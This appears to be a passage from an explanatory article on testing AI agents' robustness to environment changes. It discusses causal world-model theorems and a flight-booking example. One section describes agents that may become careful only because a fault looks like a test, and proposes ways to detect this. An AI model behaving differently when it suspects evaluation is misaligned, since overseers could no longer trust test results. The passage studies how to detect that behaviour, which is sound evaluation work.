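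Most models' robustness to tool faults and format changes was already close to the maximum, which may partly explain why the overall score moved so little. Models still differed in how well they handled reworded instructions, and the latest ones improved modestly. The study's current results page, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, reports the same pattern and describes robustness as saturated.

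That seems to contradict the many tests in which agents lost a third or more of their successes after a change. The studies probably sampled different kinds of changes. Here, most of the faults gave a visible signal, such as a timeout or error message, and the format changes didn't alter the data's meaning. The tests with large losses used plausible wrong answers, outdated observations or obstacles chosen to defeat the agent's usual approach. The researchers who reported the near-perfect scores caution that their disturbances cover only some of those that agents meet in practice. Their results are encouraging for ordinary technical faults, but they don't carry over to silent changes.

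### What an agent that handles every change must know

Even if no practical test can include every change, an evaluator might be able to infer that an agent understands its environment well enough to handle the rest. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) seems to support this inference by proving that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model describes which things in an environment affect which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict what happens when someone changes one of them.

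Let σ be a change, π_σ the agent's policy under that change, and π\*_σ the best possible policy. Writing *V_σ* for the average score under the change, the agent has to satisfy

*V_σ*(π_σ) ≥ *V_σ*(π\*_σ) − δ

for every σ in the set, where δ is the largest shortfall allowed. It is then possible to work out from the agent's policies alone an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The error in each of the model's probabilities is at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

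The theorem has several conditions:

- The set contains every local change, meaning one that alters a variable without reference to the others, and every random mixture of such changes.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score.
- The best decision differs between at least some versions of the environment.
- The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions only where the numbers happen to cancel out exactly.

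The result holds even when the agent is told which change has occurred. This makes it stronger, because an agent needs at least as much knowledge to handle unannounced changes.

The proof works by finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose that, in a version of the flight task, the agent has to choose without seeing the current fares. It knows that the morning flight normally costs £120 and the midday flight £135, and that the morning fare will rise with probability *q*. If the raised fare is £142, the morning flight costs £120 + £22*q* on average, so the agent should switch to midday when *q* passes 15/22, or about 0.68. An agent that switches at 0.5 is acting as if the raised fare were £150. We can therefore use the switching point to work out the raised fare implied by the agent's policy.

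Suppose the evaluator tests only *q* = 0 and *q* = 1. The agent passes both tests if it buys the morning flight when the fare never rises and the midday flight when the fare always rises. Passing shows only that the agent acts as if the raised fare were above £135. Agents that estimated the raised fare at £136 or £500 would also pass, and each would choose badly for some values of *q* between 0 and 1.

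Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that an agent succeeds on every change in a vast set, but a test covers only a handful of them. They expect that robustness to a smaller set would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. Their result also implies that an agent without an accurate causal model must do badly on at least one change in the full set, though it doesn't identify that change or show how often it occurs in practice.

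The condition on decisions also excludes most agent tasks, because an agent's early actions in a run affect what it can do later. Choosing among three flights meets the condition if the choice doesn't affect the fares. Richens and Everitt think the proof could be extended to the excluded tasks.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover long sequences of actions, but they replace changes in the environment with new goals. Their agent has to achieve any goal made up of at most *n* steps, with a success rate of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If an action leads to some outcome with true probability *P*, the agent's policy determines an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

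√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an outcome that occurs 90% of the time, an agent with *n* = 50 and δ = 0.2 must have an estimate of the probability that is within about 7 percentage points. The bound is much less useful for rare events. For an outcome that occurs 1% of the time, it allows an error of 2.2 points, so the agent could act as if the outcome never happened. A competent travel agent might therefore never have learned that fares occasionally rise between search and payment.

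The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and that the rules governing it never change. A site whose fares rise at random at a fixed rate could satisfy the second assumption, but one that changes what its payment form accepts would not. A change the agent can't see violates the first assumption. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two results that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. A high score across many tasks in a stable environment is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes can perform perfectly without a model of the environment.

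### A habit, a reaction to the test, or adaptation

An agent may succeed because of a fixed habit that is more reliable than luck but narrower than general adaptability, such as rereading the fares before every payment. That may be enough for a user who worries only about fares, but it won't help if something else changes, such as the baggage rules.

An agent may also become careful because the fault looks artificial. Many test faults are deliberately obvious, such as a negative price. In the ToolMaze tests, warning agents about tool failures raised several models' scores considerably, and an absurd price might have the same effect. The agent would then do better in the test than with a believable fare rise, where nothing prompts it to be careful.

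A few variations on the flight task would separate these explanations.

| What happens | Fixed habit of rereading fares | Caution only after an odd fault | Broader adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Rereads the fares | Doesn't reread them | May reread them |
| The morning fare rises to £142 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| One fare briefly appears as −£5, then the morning fare rises to £142 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
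| The airline moves the morning flight to Saturday, and only the flight's own page shows it | Fails | Fails unless it happens to open that page | Passes |

The brief negative fare is most informative when the evaluator also adds it to runs in which nothing else changes. If agents reread the fares in 10% of ordinary runs and 80% of runs with only the glitch, the glitch is prompting most of the rereading. The agent may suspect a test, or it may reasonably think the site is unreliable. To help distinguish the two, the evaluator could compare the glitch with an equally noticeable fault copied from a real service's records. If only the artificial glitch makes the agent more careful, suspicion of a test is the more likely explanation.

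The agent's written reasoning can help show that it suspected a test if it mentions one, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that it didn't. Xu and colleagues found no sign that the agent suspected altered input in any of the 30 failures they read, but they didn't read successful runs for comparison.

The paired impossible and solvable tasks described earlier also expose agents that always respond the same way, because no single response passes both. *Bench2Robust* (2026) uses three cases: the original approach still works, the agent has to switch to another approach, or no approach works.

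The same study shows that such recovery can depend heavily on help during the run. On shop tasks held back from training, giving the agent structured information for recovering from failures raised its robustness by 16.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning kept a gain of only 6.3 points without that information, while combining the training with the information raised robustness by 20.7 points.
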